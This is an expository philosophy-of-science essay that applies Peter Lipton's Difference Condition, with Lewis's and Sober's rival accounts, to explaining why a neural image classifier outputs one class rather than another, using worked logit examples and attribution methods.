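# Lipton's Difference Condition and the Explanation of Classifier Outputs

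## What does "why class A rather than class B" ask about a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, or class, from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Their outputs depend on numbers set by training on labelled examples, so nobody can find the reason for an output by reading the code. People who want a reason often ask why the classifier gave one label rather than another. Philosophers studied questions of this form before the current interest in explaining machines. In his 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton proposed a rule for answering them, which he called the Difference Condition. It is now often cited in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of such systems understandable. Lipton's own examples were illnesses, famines and trips to the theatre, and whether the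 rule fits neural networks is a separate question. Some philosophers, including Dennis Temple, doubt that comparative questions need their own rule.

### A crow, not a magpie

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "crow" and a user asks why. A reasonable answer lists whatever in the picture led to that output: the beak, feathers, wings, feet and black plumage. If the user instead asks, "Why crow rather than magpie?", most of that list is useless. Miller (2018), who gives this example in *Contrastive Explanation* (a paper that shares its title with Lipton's), points out that someone who asks this already takes the animal for a bird, and magpies have beaks, feathers, wings and feet too. A good answer is that the bird in the photo is black, while a magpie is partly white.

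"Why P rather than Q?" is a contrastive question. P, the event that happened, is called the fact, and Q, the alternative that did not happen, is called the foil. Here the classifier's output, "crow", is the fact, and "magpie" is the foil.

The fact is an event in a computer, which is easily confused with a fact about the bird. A crow is a crow because of its ancestry, not its black plumage. Miller makes the same point about spiders. Genes make a real spider a spider, but a program that sorts arthropods by counting legs and eyes outputs "spider" because of the legs and eyes. So a feature can cause the label without causing what the label describes. A user can also expect a true answer when the classifier is wrong. If it had labelled the crow "magpie", the user could ask "why magpie rather than crow?"

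People often leave the foil unstated. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of asking why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a fair reply to someone who wonders why Adam didn't throw the apple away, but not to someone who wonders why he chose it over the other fruit. Miller adds that people tend to ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, so the foil is usually what they expected, and it gives the person answering a good idea of what the questioner doesn't know.

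A contrastive answer can therefore be much shorter than a full explanation. In the example from *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), a spout may be enough to explain why an image counts as a teapot rather than a vase, even though that answer leaves out most of what makes something a teapot.

### The difference condition

Lipton held that explaining an event usually means giving information about its causes. But an event's causal history includes every event that led to it, directly or indirectly, and most of these explain nothing to the person asking. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton imagines students who try to explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang, which is a real cause of the lateness.

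Which causes of an event are worth citing depends partly on the foil, even though the event and its causes stay the same. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than another country that also had a drought. To explain that, one might cite the Indian government's failure to build up food reserves.

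Lipton's difference condition is a general statement of what a right answer contains. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, where "not-Q" means that Q did not happen. The answer has to cite a cause of P and, in the 1990 wording, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". Lyons (2006), reviewing the second edition of Lipton's book *Inference to the Best Explanation*, quotes a version with "case" in place of "history". "Case" is looser because it could mean another patient or another year, while "history" sounds like the particular chain of events that ended with Q not happening.

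Lipton's stock example is paresis, a partial paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, because it is a cause of his paresis and Jones's medical history contains no corresponding event, which would be Jones's own syphilis. A third man, Doe, had syphilis but never developed paresis. Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it can't explain why he rather than Doe developed it, because Doe's history does contain the corresponding event.

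Lipton never defined "corresponding event". He said that in practice it is usually clear which event is meant, and in the paresis case it is. His argument for requiring an actual difference between histories, rather than an imagined one, is longer.

"Jones had paresis" is a compatible foil to "Smith had paresis" because both could have been true. Other foils are incompatible because the fact rules them out. For example, if Johnson alone won a race, Christie did not. Lipton meant the condition to cover both kinds of foil.

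### What happens inside the classifier

Applying this to the crow photo requires knowing what causes are available. A neural network turns an input into an output in stages. The input is a grid of numbers recording each pixel's colour. The first layer computes a new list of numbers from the grid, the next layer computes another list from that one, and so on. Each number in these lists is the activation of one unit. Other numbers, called weights, determine how much each activation contributes to the numbers in the next list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every picture, while the activations change from picture to picture. One computation from input to output is called a run, or forward pass.

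In the final step, for each class, the network multiplies every activation in the last hidden layer (the last list before the output) by that class's weight for it and adds up the products, usually with a constant. The sum is the class's logit, a raw score that may be positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

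Suppose a network has no constants, three classes (crow, magpie and emu) and three units in its last hidden layer. The first unit responds to feathers, the second to a black belly and the third to a white belly, though units in real networks seldom match nameable features this neatly. The weights on these units are (2, 2, −1) for crow, (2, −1, 2) for magpie and (1, 0, 0) for emu. A crow photo produces the activations (2, 1.5, 0). The table gives each unit's activation times its weight for each class, and the differences between classes.

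| Unit | Activation | Crow logit | Magpie logit | Emu logit | Crow minus magpie | Crow minus emu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black belly | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| White belly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives about 1,096.6 for crow, 12.2 for magpie and 7.4 for emu. It then divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 0.982, 0.011 and 0.007. The classifier outputs "crow".

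Someone who asks only "why crow?" and looks at the crow column will put feathers first, since they supply 4 of the 7 points. But feathers also supply 4 points to magpie, so they don't separate the two classes. The whole 4.5-point gap comes from the black belly, which adds 3 points to crow and subtracts 1.5 from magpie. Feathers do account for 2 points of the 5-point gap between crow and emu. The arithmetic is therefore consistent with Miller's remark about crows and magpies, and whether feathers belong in the answer depends on the foil.

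The logit difference, which is the fact's logit minus the foil's, is the natural quantity to look at when someone asks about two classes, because under softmax it alone determines the ratio of their probabilities. Crow is about 90 times as probable as magpie because their logits differ by 4.5 and e to the power 4.5 is about 90. The emu's logit doesn't affect this ratio.

Changing one activation at a time gives much the same result. With feathers set to 0, crow still leads magpie by 4.5. With the black belly set to 0, the two tie at 4 points each. The white belly's row is all zeros, so a method that divides up the logit difference this way gives it no credit. But if its activation had been 1.5, crow and magpie would have tied at 5.5, so the absence of white, which Miller's answer mentions, does matter to this output.

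Real networks show the same cancelling. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied "why P rather than Q?" for ResNet50, a widely used image network, with classes from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs. They took the activations just before the output and extracted ten recurring patterns, or concepts, for a given class. They then divided the logit difference among the concepts by adding up how it changes as the concepts rise from zero to their actual values. For a network whose last step is a weighted sum, this amounts to multiplying each activation by the difference between its two weights, as in the last two columns of the table.

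The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. For this pair, several important concepts raised both logits substantially, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled. Visser and colleagues read these concepts as shared evidence of a hound or a dog. One concept extracted for beagles even raised the foxhound logit more than the beagle logit. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair a wider set of concepts raised the beagle logit while hardly changing the ridgeback logit.

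The team also tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing concepts. Removing the highest-ranked concepts moved the logit difference in the predicted direction more than removing random ones did. They advise against relying on the exact sizes of the scores, because extracting concepts loses some information. The concepts also came only from the fact's class, so the method could easily miss a feature that only foxhounds have.

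### One label or several

The crow classifier outputs exactly one class, so "magpie" is an incompatible foil, but some classifiers can output several classes at once. Google's introductory course on machine learning explains that softmax assumes each example belongs to exactly one class. For a picture of a bowl holding both apples and oranges, it recommends scoring each label independently. The sigmoid function maps each logit to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other logits, so the scores need not sum to one. The classifier can then output every label whose score passes a cut-off.

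Applying a sigmoid to the crow photo's logits gives scores of about 0.999 for crow, 0.924 for magpie and 0.881 for emu, so a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would output all three labels. "Why crow rather than magpie?" would then wrongly assume that the system had not output "magpie". Training for that design would push the wrong labels' scores down. If only "crow" passed the cut-off, the question would make sense again, but magpie would now be a compatible foil, because a photo of both birds could properly get both labels. Whether the foil is compatible therefore depends on a design choice that the user may know nothing about.

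### Two patients, one run

Lipton's rule looks easy to apply to these numbers. The fact to be explained is that the network output "crow", and the activation of 1.5 for the black belly is one of its causes. The remaining step is to find a corresponding event that is absent from the history of not-magpie.

In the paresis case, we can find the difference by looking at Jones's own medical history, which doesn't include syphilis. Gijsbers even says that the question about Smith and Jones calls for two explanations, one of why Smith fell ill and one of why Jones did not. By contrast, in Gijsbers's view, explaining why Adam ate the apple already explains why he didn't throw it away.

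In the network's single run on the crow photo, the black-belly activation raised the crow logit and lowered the magpie logit, so it helped to produce "crow" and to prevent "magpie". The activation therefore belongs to the history of not-magpie as well as the history of "crow", but the Difference Condition requires that no corresponding event occur in the history of not-magpie. Lipton conceded that his model "only works smoothly" where there are two actual instances, one in which the effect occurs and one in which it doesn't. A single run provides the first, and it is not obvious what could serve as the second.

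## Why does Lipton require an actual causal difference, and what does he leave open?

Lipton arrived at the Difference Condition by rejecting two simpler accounts of contrastive explanation. Neither account needs a second actual case, so either would be easier to apply to a single run of a network. It therefore matters whether he was right to reject them.

His main argument against both relies on compatible foils, where P and Q could both have happened. The P and Q in "Why P rather than Q?" often compete, but they don't have to. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize won't withdraw the question on learning that the committee sometimes awards two prizes. *Making a Difference* concludes that such a question presupposes only that P happened and Q didn't.

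### The exclusion model

The simplest account has two steps: explain why P happened, then point out that P ruled out Q. Lipton calls this the exclusion model and refers his readers to Temple for it. (In Ruben's version, which Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, summarises, P "eclipses" Q, a broader idea than causal prevention.)

The model cannot explain a contrast when the foil is compatible with the fact. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting paresis, so there is no step from P to the failure of Q. Yet we can explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis by pointing out that only Smith had syphilis.

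The exclusion model also goes wrong where P does rule out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, which suits him and Williams equally well but doesn't suit Christie. The altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams did. On the model, Johnson's victory rules out a win by either rival in the same way, so whatever explains why he won rather than one of them should also explain why he won rather than the other.

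The crow classifier has the same problem. "Crow" excludes "magpie" and "emu", so the feathers would belong in the answers to both questions, even though they help to separate crow only from emu.

### Lewis's trip to Monash

The other account Lipton considers comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that people who ask a contrastive question indicate which information they want. They are asking for whatever belongs to the causal history of the fact and wouldn't have belonged to the history of the foil if the foil had occurred.

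Lewis's example is his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. Another cause of the trip was that he liked places with good friends and plenty of trains. But that doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than the other places, because it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of them.

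Lipton restates the account as requiring a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had occurred. He credits it with handling the race, since the altitude would have been a cause of Williams's winning but not of Christie's. It also does fairly well on the crow photo. If the network had output "magpie", the feathers would presumably have been among the causes, while the black belly, which lowers the magpie logit, would not.

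The emu is a harder case for Lewis's test. Feathers also raise the emu logit, so they would have been a cause of "emu", and the test excludes them even though they supply 2 of the 5 points by which crow leads. Because the test is yes-or-no, it cannot account for a cause that favours both classes but favours one of them more.

Lipton's own objection is that the test is too weak, because almost any cause passes when the foil is compatible with the fact. Smith's syphilis can't explain why he rather than Doe got paresis, because Doe had syphilis too. Yet it passes the test, because it caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Doe's, which would have come from Doe's own syphilis.

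Lipton then changes the Monash story to show that the same problem can arise with incompatible foils. Suppose Lewis could go to only one of the two universities and Oxford had invited him as well. The invitation from Monash no longer explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. But it still passes Lewis's test, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

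Asking about types of cause instead of particular causes is an obvious repair, but it can rule out good explanations as well as bad ones. On this version, a cause of P explains why P rather than Q only if no event of the same type would have caused Q, had Q occurred. Suppose Lewis only goes where someone invites him, so that if he had gone to Oxford, an invitation would have been among the causes. The repaired test then correctly rejects the Monash invitation as an explanation of why he went to Monash rather than Oxford when both universities invited him. But it also rejects that invitation when only Monash invited him, even though it is then a good explanation.

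| Does the Monash invitation explain why Monash rather than Oxford? | Only Monash invited him | Both invited him |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive answer | Yes | No |
| Exclusion model | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis's account | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis's account, repaired by type | No | No |
| Difference Condition | Yes | No |

The two situations differ only in whether Oxford actually sent an invitation. Lewis's test and its repair both depend on what would have caused a trip to Oxford, which is the same whatever Oxford actually did. So each test must give the same answer in both columns. This is Lipton's best argument for requiring an actual difference.

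Lewis's wording does leave him some room to reply. He wrote about information, and the same invitation can supply different information depending on how it is described. "Monash invited me" would not have been true of the history of a trip to Oxford, but "the place I went to had invited me" would have been. His account then depends on choosing the right description, and he gives no rule for that.

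### Mill's method and the difference model

For a better account, Lipton borrows the method of difference from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. The method, Mill's version of the controlled experiment, compares two instances that share every possible cause except one. If the effect occurs only in the instance with the extra factor, that factor is a cause. For example, if the only plausibly relevant difference between Smith's and Jones's medical histories is that Smith had syphilis, one may infer that syphilis causes paresis.

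Mill reasons from effects to causes, whereas an explanation uses causes to account for effects. But both compare an instance where something happened with one where it didn't, looking for an earlier difference. Lipton's "difference model" uses the same structure. He says that in many cases, a contrastive explanation is a cause in the fact's instance with no cause of the same type in the foil's instance. The Monash invitation therefore explains the choice of Monash over Oxford if and only if Oxford sent no invitation. If Johnson took steroids, that explains why he rather than Christie won if and only if Christie didn't take them too.

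Both the method and a good contrastive question need two instances that are otherwise alike. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, quotes Lipton's requirement that fact and foil share "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out."

Aizawa doubts that the likeness to experiments is as close as Lipton thought. Lipton applied his account to Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated why childbed fever killed more women in one maternity clinic than in another. The weather was the same in both, so it couldn't explain the contrast. Aizawa grants this, but points out that experimenters often ask about two things that both happened. The physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley found that a nerve fibre's initial current ran inward when the surrounding fluid contained sodium and outward when it didn't. Neither result is a foil, because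 both occurred. The objection weakens Lipton's theory of how scientists infer causes more than it weakens the Difference Condition, which only has to cover cases where Q failed to happen.

### Five things a fuller account would have to settle

Lipton thought his model gave a better picture than its rivals, but he also called it "clearly too simple as it stands" and listed five questions he left unanswered.

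One question Lipton leaves open is how to choose the type a cause falls under, which determines whether it has a counterpart in the other case. If Smith's syphilis counts simply as an infection, Jones has almost certainly had one too, and the syphilis can't explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If it counts as an infection caught on a particular night in a particular town, nothing in Doe's history matches it, and it explains why Smith rather than Doe fell ill, even though Doe also had syphilis. The condition gives sensible answers only once the type is fixed, because broad types rule out nearly every cause and narrow ones let nearly every cause in.

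The word "corresponding" also needs an analysis. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis in 1979, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton wanted a principled account of which absences count, but didn't give one. More than thirty years after he first stated the condition, *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates it into description logics, formal languages for stating what belongs to which category, but still leaves the condition's precise interpretation open.

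Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, found a related gap. Daisy's plant died because she didn't water it. The difference is an event missing from the history of the fact, but Lipton's condition as worded requires a cause that is present there. They amend the condition so that the event can be present in the history of either the fact or the foil and absent from the other. They also address the worry that nobody else watered the plant either. The foil people have in mind is the plant staying alive in Daisy's house with Daisy looking after it as usual, which doesn't involve strangers watering it.

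Miller's answer about the crow photo cites the missing white. It is hard to see how Lipton's wording would allow this, but the amended version does if white appears in some history leading to "magpie".

Lipton also worries about cases where only one thing happened. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature was rising. A particle swerved rather than moving in a straight line because it passed through a field. In each case the cause clearly made the difference, but there is no second thermometer that was cooling and no second particle that missed the field, so it makes little sense to call a corresponding event absent. Lewis's two destinations are incompatible, just as rising and falling are, but they avoid this difficulty because Oxford is a real place that either sent a letter or didn't. Of the questions Lipton leaves open, this one matters most for classifiers,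 because a run on one photo is also a single instance with one outcome.

Lipton also considers requiring that the corresponding event, had it occurred, would have been a cause of the foil, but he doesn't decide. Suppose Jones is immune to paresis and never had syphilis. Smith's syphilis has no counterpart in Jones's history, so it meets the condition as Lipton states it. But giving Jones syphilis would not have given him paresis, and many people would want the explanation to mention his immunity.

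Lavelle and colleagues use a test they call difference closure, in which they make the history of the fact just like the history of the foil and see whether the foil's outcome follows. Daisy's housekeeper admits he didn't water the plant, but points out that she had been overwatering it for months and that it had botrytis, a fungal disease that kills plants whether or not they are watered. Watering it would not have saved it, so the missing water doesn't explain its death.

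Finally, the real histories of a fact and its foil usually differ in several ways, and some differences may favour the fact while others favour the foil. Lipton asks what an explanation has to include in such cases. For a neural network, one can at least compare the differences in a common unit, by adding and subtracting their contributions to the logit difference. There is no such unit for comparing the effects of poor rainfall, good roads and a corrupt ministry on a famine. Even for a network, though, adding up contributions doesn't settle whether a good answer has to mention the differences that favoured the foil.

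### What a foil holds fixed

After listing these problems, Lipton asks why people use foils at all. His answer starts from Mill. The ideal comparison would be between Smith with paresis and Smith without it, but nobody can observe both, so an investigator compares Smith with Jones instead. Lipton thinks contrastive questions often work the same way. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis usually wants to know what made the difference between Smith's having it and not having it. Those two outcomes are incompatible, which is why "rather than" suggests a competition even when the stated foil is compatible with the fact.

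The direct question "Why does Smith have paresis rather than not?" is difficult because it requires a backward counterfactual, a claim about what would have been different earlier if something later had been different. Ordinary counterfactuals run forward and are often clearly true. For example, if Johnson had never trained, he wouldn't have won. Backward counterfactuals are much vaguer. If a match had not lit, it is unclear whether someone would still have struck it.

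Lewis had noticed this vagueness and adopted a strict rule, the "standard resolution", on which the past would have been exactly the same even if the present had been different. Lipton thought this an overreaction and raised two objections. One is that if the laws of nature are deterministic, the same past always leads to the same present, so a different present with the same past would require different laws. Then if a certain reader had not seen Lipton's article, the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis accepted this consequence. Lipton found it incredible enough to refute the view, though someone who shares Lewis's intuitions has no reason to agree.

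The other objection is harder to dismiss because it uses Lewis's own account of contrast, which requires us to say what would have caused him to go to Oxford. If he had gone there, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets, so earlier events would have been different. If instead nothing had changed until a last-minute miracle, Lewis would have behaved exactly like a man on his way to Monash and then somehow found himself in Oxford. We could not then say that his wish to be with friends would have caused his being in Oxford and that the Monash invitation would not.

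Another of Lewis's examples also makes a claim about a different past. He flew to Brisbane because he had too little time to go by train, and he adds that if he had gone by train, a shortage of time could not have been part of the causal history. Lewis could reply that a "standard" resolution allows exceptions, including contrastive questions, but he would then need another way to decide how the past changes.

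For a neural network, the miracle would be an arithmetic error, because with the same weights and the same photo, the crow classifier could output "magpie" only if it got a sum wrong. Nobody who asks "why crow rather than magpie?" is curious about such an error, so something earlier than the arithmetic has to vary, and the asker needs some way to indicate what.

In Lipton's view, a specific foil does this in two ways, one of which he calls focussing. There are countless ways for Johnson not to win, and they would require different histories, but "Johnson lost to Christie" is much narrower. Without such a foil, the question can be too broad to have one good answer. Lavelle and colleagues discuss Lipton's example of a flagpole that is 12 metres high because the tallest tree at the timber merchant's was that height. This explains why the pole isn't taller but not why it isn't shorter. In his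 1990 paper, Lipton proposed answering questions without a specific foil by citing an event that is absent from as many of the relevant alternative histories as possible. He left out remote possibilities, such as the flagpole having been a watermelon.

The other way is fixing, which means holding constant whatever the fact and the foil share. Lipton asks, roughly, how Smith's past would have differed if he had not had paresis but his past had stayed the same wherever it resembled Jones's. In the famine example, comparing this year with other years holds the lack of food reserves constant, which leaves the drought as the difference. Comparing India with other drought-stricken countries holds the drought constant, which leaves the lack of reserves. The person asking doesn't need to know what the similarities are, because the choice of foil fixes them all.

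Fixing also gives the right verdict when both universities invited Lewis. The Monash invitation then stays in place when one imagines him going to Oxford, so something else must explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke shows the practical benefit most clearly. Suppose God gave the owner a full derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. It would list many causes that a healthy engine also needs, and removing one of those might stop the car altogether. An answer to "why is it smoking rather than running normally?" is far more useful to a mechanic. Nobody could write out a full derivation of Lewis's trip to Melbourne, but anyone with access to a neural network's weights can write out every multiplication that led from the photo to "crow". That list alone doesn't show which numbers separate a crow from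 a magpie.

Lipton suggested adding a counterfactual component of this kind to his difference model and hoped it might cover the mercury and the particle, but he didn't develop the idea. Focussing still works there, since "the mercury fell" is a definite alternative to "the mercury rose". Fixing helps less, because it keeps what the fact's history shares with the history of the foil's instance, and with only one thermometer there is no second history to compare.

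Lavelle and colleagues say that in such cases we have to construct the foil's history from the actual one by choosing a point where events would have branched off. The choice isn't always obvious. If Clover leaves the milk out and it goes off, we can explain this by saying that she didn't put it back in the fridge, or that a phone call about a job interview distracted her, and the two explanations put the branch in different places. Lavelle and colleagues suggest that people usually imagine things would have gone on much as before. That works for a plant that was alive yesterday or a particle already moving in a straight line, but a classifier that starts afresh on each photo has no earlier course to continue.

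## Does the rejected class have a causal history of its own in a single run?

In a single run, the history of "not magpie" has to come from the run that produced "crow". The same three activations produced crow's score of 7 and magpie's 2.5, so they are causes of both results. If a causal history contains every event that led to a result, the two histories are the same. No cause of "crow" is then missing from the history of "not magpie", so no answer can satisfy Lipton's condition read literally.

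Counting only events on which the result depended as causes makes things worse. "Crow" depended on the emu score staying below 7, but "not magpie" didn't, because magpie's 2.5 would have lost to crow's 7 whatever the emu score was. The low emu score is therefore a cause of "crow" that is absent from the history of "not magpie", so it meets the condition. But it doesn't explain why the output was "crow" rather than "magpie".

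### One cause, two results

In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* (2020), Elliott Sober says he thinks Lipton's rule fits contrasts with separate causes, like the medical histories of Smith and Jones, but fails when one cause produces both results. Suppose a coin with a heavy bias towards heads lands heads. The bias explains both why it landed heads rather than tails and why it didn't land tails, so the same cause appears in both histories. Sober's other example is Willy Sutton, who robbed a bank rather than a candy store because he wanted as much money as possible and believed the bank had more. The same desire and belief explain why he didn't rob the candy store.

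The wording of a question doesn't show which pattern applies. Sober asks why Willy rather than Sue robbed the bank. If they belonged to the same gang and tossed a coin for the job, one cause determined both outcomes. If they never met and Sue never considered robbing a bank, the outcomes have separate causal histories, and Lipton's rule works. In 1986 Sober made the opposite mistake, claiming that every such question presupposes a common cause, but the paresis case shows that this is false.

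A run of a classifier is like the coin toss, as is Lipton's thermometer. Sober intends his condition to cover both patterns. On his account, X explains why E happened rather than A if X describes causes of E and of A's not happening, and X makes E more probable than A. A fair coin therefore can't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Syphilis can't explain why a man developed paresis rather than not, because most people with syphilis never develop it.

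If we treat the softmax outputs as the probabilities, this condition does well on the crow photo:

- Setting the feathers to 0 lowers the probability of "crow" from 0.982 to 0.943, but it also lowers "magpie" slightly, from 0.0109 to 0.0105. The feathers therefore did nothing to prevent "magpie", and they drop out of the answer.
- Setting the black belly to 0 leaves crow and magpie level at 0.468 each, so the black belly stays in.
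- The feathers cut the probability of "emu" from 0.047 to 0.007, so they belong in the answer to "why crow rather than emu?".

But softmax outputs are not the chances of getting each label, because this classifier always outputs the class with the highest score. Sober means objective probabilities, and given the photo and the weights, the objective probability of "crow" is 1, so comparing probabilities adds nothing.

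A third class can also distort the verdict. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 for the fact, 2 for the foil and 0 for another class, and the current probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Strengthening the feature raises the fact's probability relative to the foil's, but it also raises the foil's probability, at the third class's expense. The feature therefore doesn't help to prevent the foil, so on Sober's condition it doesn't explain the contrast.

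### Counting contributions class by class

Another option is to look for two instances inside the run. The network actually computes one sum for crow and another for magpie, so we could treat each sum as an instance and each contribution to it as an event. The black belly adds 3 points to crow's sum and takes 1.5 from magpie's, so the event "the black belly raised this class's score" occurs in one and not in the other. The feathers raise both scores, so they don't count as a difference. This seems to satisfy Lipton's condition with an actual difference, without an imagined history.

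The emu is as awkward here as it was for Lewis's test, because we again face the problem of choosing types. If the event is "the feathers raised this class's score", it occurs in both sums, so the feathers fail the condition even though they add 4 points to crow and only 2 to emu. If the event is "the feathers added 4 points", it has no counterpart in the emu sum, but by that standard almost every contribution passes, since two classes rarely receive exactly the same amount.

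It is simpler to drop the absence requirement and compare sizes of influence, as the shares of the logit difference already do. Each unit's share is its activation times the difference between its weights for the fact and the foil, so with magpie as the foil, the feathers get 0 and the black belly gets 4.5. On this unequal-influence reading, a cause explains the contrast to the extent that it favoured the fact over the foil.

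### Why only the difference survives

Unequal influence also has a firmer basis than class-by-class contributions, which depend on something that has no effect on the probabilities.

Take any unit and add the same number to its weight for every class. Each class's logit changes by that number times the activation, so all the logits move by the same amount, c. Softmax then gives class k the probability

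e^(logit k + c) / sum over all classes j of e^(logit j + c)

The amount c may vary from photo to photo, but it is the same for every class. The factor e^c therefore appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original on every possible photo. A unit's contribution to each class has changed, but the difference between two classes' weights has not, because the added number cancels in the subtraction.

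Suppose we subtract 1.5 from every class's feather weight and add 2 to every class's black-belly weight. The table shows the contributions on the crow photo before and after.

| | Feathers, original | Feathers, altered | Black belly, original | Black belly, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Magpie | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Emu | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Crow minus magpie | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
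| Crow minus emu | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Even the logits for this photo stay at 7, 2.5 and 2, but the class-by-class verdicts change. The black belly now raises both crow and magpie, so it can no longer explain "crow rather than magpie". The feathers raise crow and lower emu, so they now count against emu. Only the last two rows stay the same.

The real network has only one set of weights, and those weights cause its outputs, but training usually gives no reason to prefer one version to the other. Most classifiers learn by reducing cross-entropy, a measure of error that depends only on the probabilities. For each unit, the changes plain gradient descent makes to the classes' weights sum to zero, so the average of those weights stays at its random starting value unless training also shrinks the weights. Part of the feathers' 4 points could therefore come from the random starting weights.

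The argument also shows that the logit difference is the only option here, up to a constant multiple. A weighted combination of the classes' contributions is unaffected by the change only if the weights sum to zero, and with just the fact and the foil, every such combination is a multiple of their difference.

Researchers have run into this several times. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, noted that a unit with equal weights to all classes has no effect after softmax, and they subtracted the average weight so that such a unit would score zero. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same quantity, computed from a late layer, to every logit of an image classifier. The outputs are identical, but heatmaps computed from the logits, meant to show which parts of a picture mattered, are strongly distorted. *How to Probe* (2025)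 presents two final layers with the same loss whose explanations look different. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that subtracting a constant can turn a feature's weights from positive to negative, so that a highlighted region disappears from the heatmap while the probability stays the same.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, proved that a single class's heatmap can be made to highlight any region without changing the model's predictions. Their proof applies to maps whose values add up to a class's logit, because adding the same pattern to every class's map leaves the predictions unchanged. Subtracting one class's map from another's cancels the added pattern, and the differences between the fact's map and those of all the other classes are enough to recover the fact's probability. For the crow photo,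 1 / (1 + e^−4.5 + e^−5) gives the correct probability, 0.982.

This mattered because Setpal and Liu wanted to stop networks from relying on backgrounds. A network they trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds scored 98% on ordinary pictures but 41% when the background suggested the wrong class. They penalised the background's influence during training, and applied the penalty to the differences between maps. If they had applied it to single-class maps, the network could have reduced the penalty by shifting all the maps together, without relying on the background any less.

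None of this applies to a classifier that scores each label separately with a sigmoid. Adding the same amount to every logit changes that classifier's outputs, so a contribution to a single logit is meaningful. But it helps explain only why the output is "crow" rather than "no crow".

### Where the exact split stops

The division into 0 and 4.5 is plain arithmetic because each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. Earlier layers also use weighted sums, but with other operations between them. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero.

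Suppose the black-belly unit gets its value from two earlier units, one for dark colour and one for the shape of a belly. It adds their values, subtracts 1.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. If both earlier units are at 1.5, the result is 1.5, as on the crow photo. Removing either one brings the black-belly unit to 0 and wipes out the whole 4.5-point gap, so by that test each supplies 4.5 points, which makes 9 in total. Integrated gradients, a method that raises both inputs together from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each along the way, gives each of them 2.25. Each method correctly measures something, and the network's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

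Integrated gradients is supposed to guarantee that the shares add up to the change in the score between the starting point and the actual input, but this can fail in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested the method on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few selected parts of the network. The selection changed as the inputs rose from zero, and the sum of the shares was far from the total change in the score. Holding the selection fixed made the error much smaller.

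So below the last layer, how much a pixel favoured crow over magpie depends on the attribution method. The logit difference is still the quantity to be divided, but it doesn't determine how to divide it.

### Tests on classifiers

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues took the vector of a text classifier's last-layer activations and kept only the part that points along the fact's weights minus the foil's weights. The discarded part supports both classes equally. For crow and magpie, the weight difference is (0, 3, −3), and the activations (2, 1.5, 0) become (0, 0.75, −0.75). The value for feathers drops to 0, while the logit difference is still 4.5.

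This step doesn't identify the features responsible, though. The reduced activations are a multiple of (0, 3, −3) for every photo, and here half of the gap is attributed to a white-belly unit that was never active. To find the features, Jacovi and colleagues changed the input or removed a concept from the activations, and measured how much this changed the fact's share of the two classes' combined probability. On the crow photo, that share is 0.989, and it stays there when the feathers are removed but falls to 0.5 when the black belly is removed.

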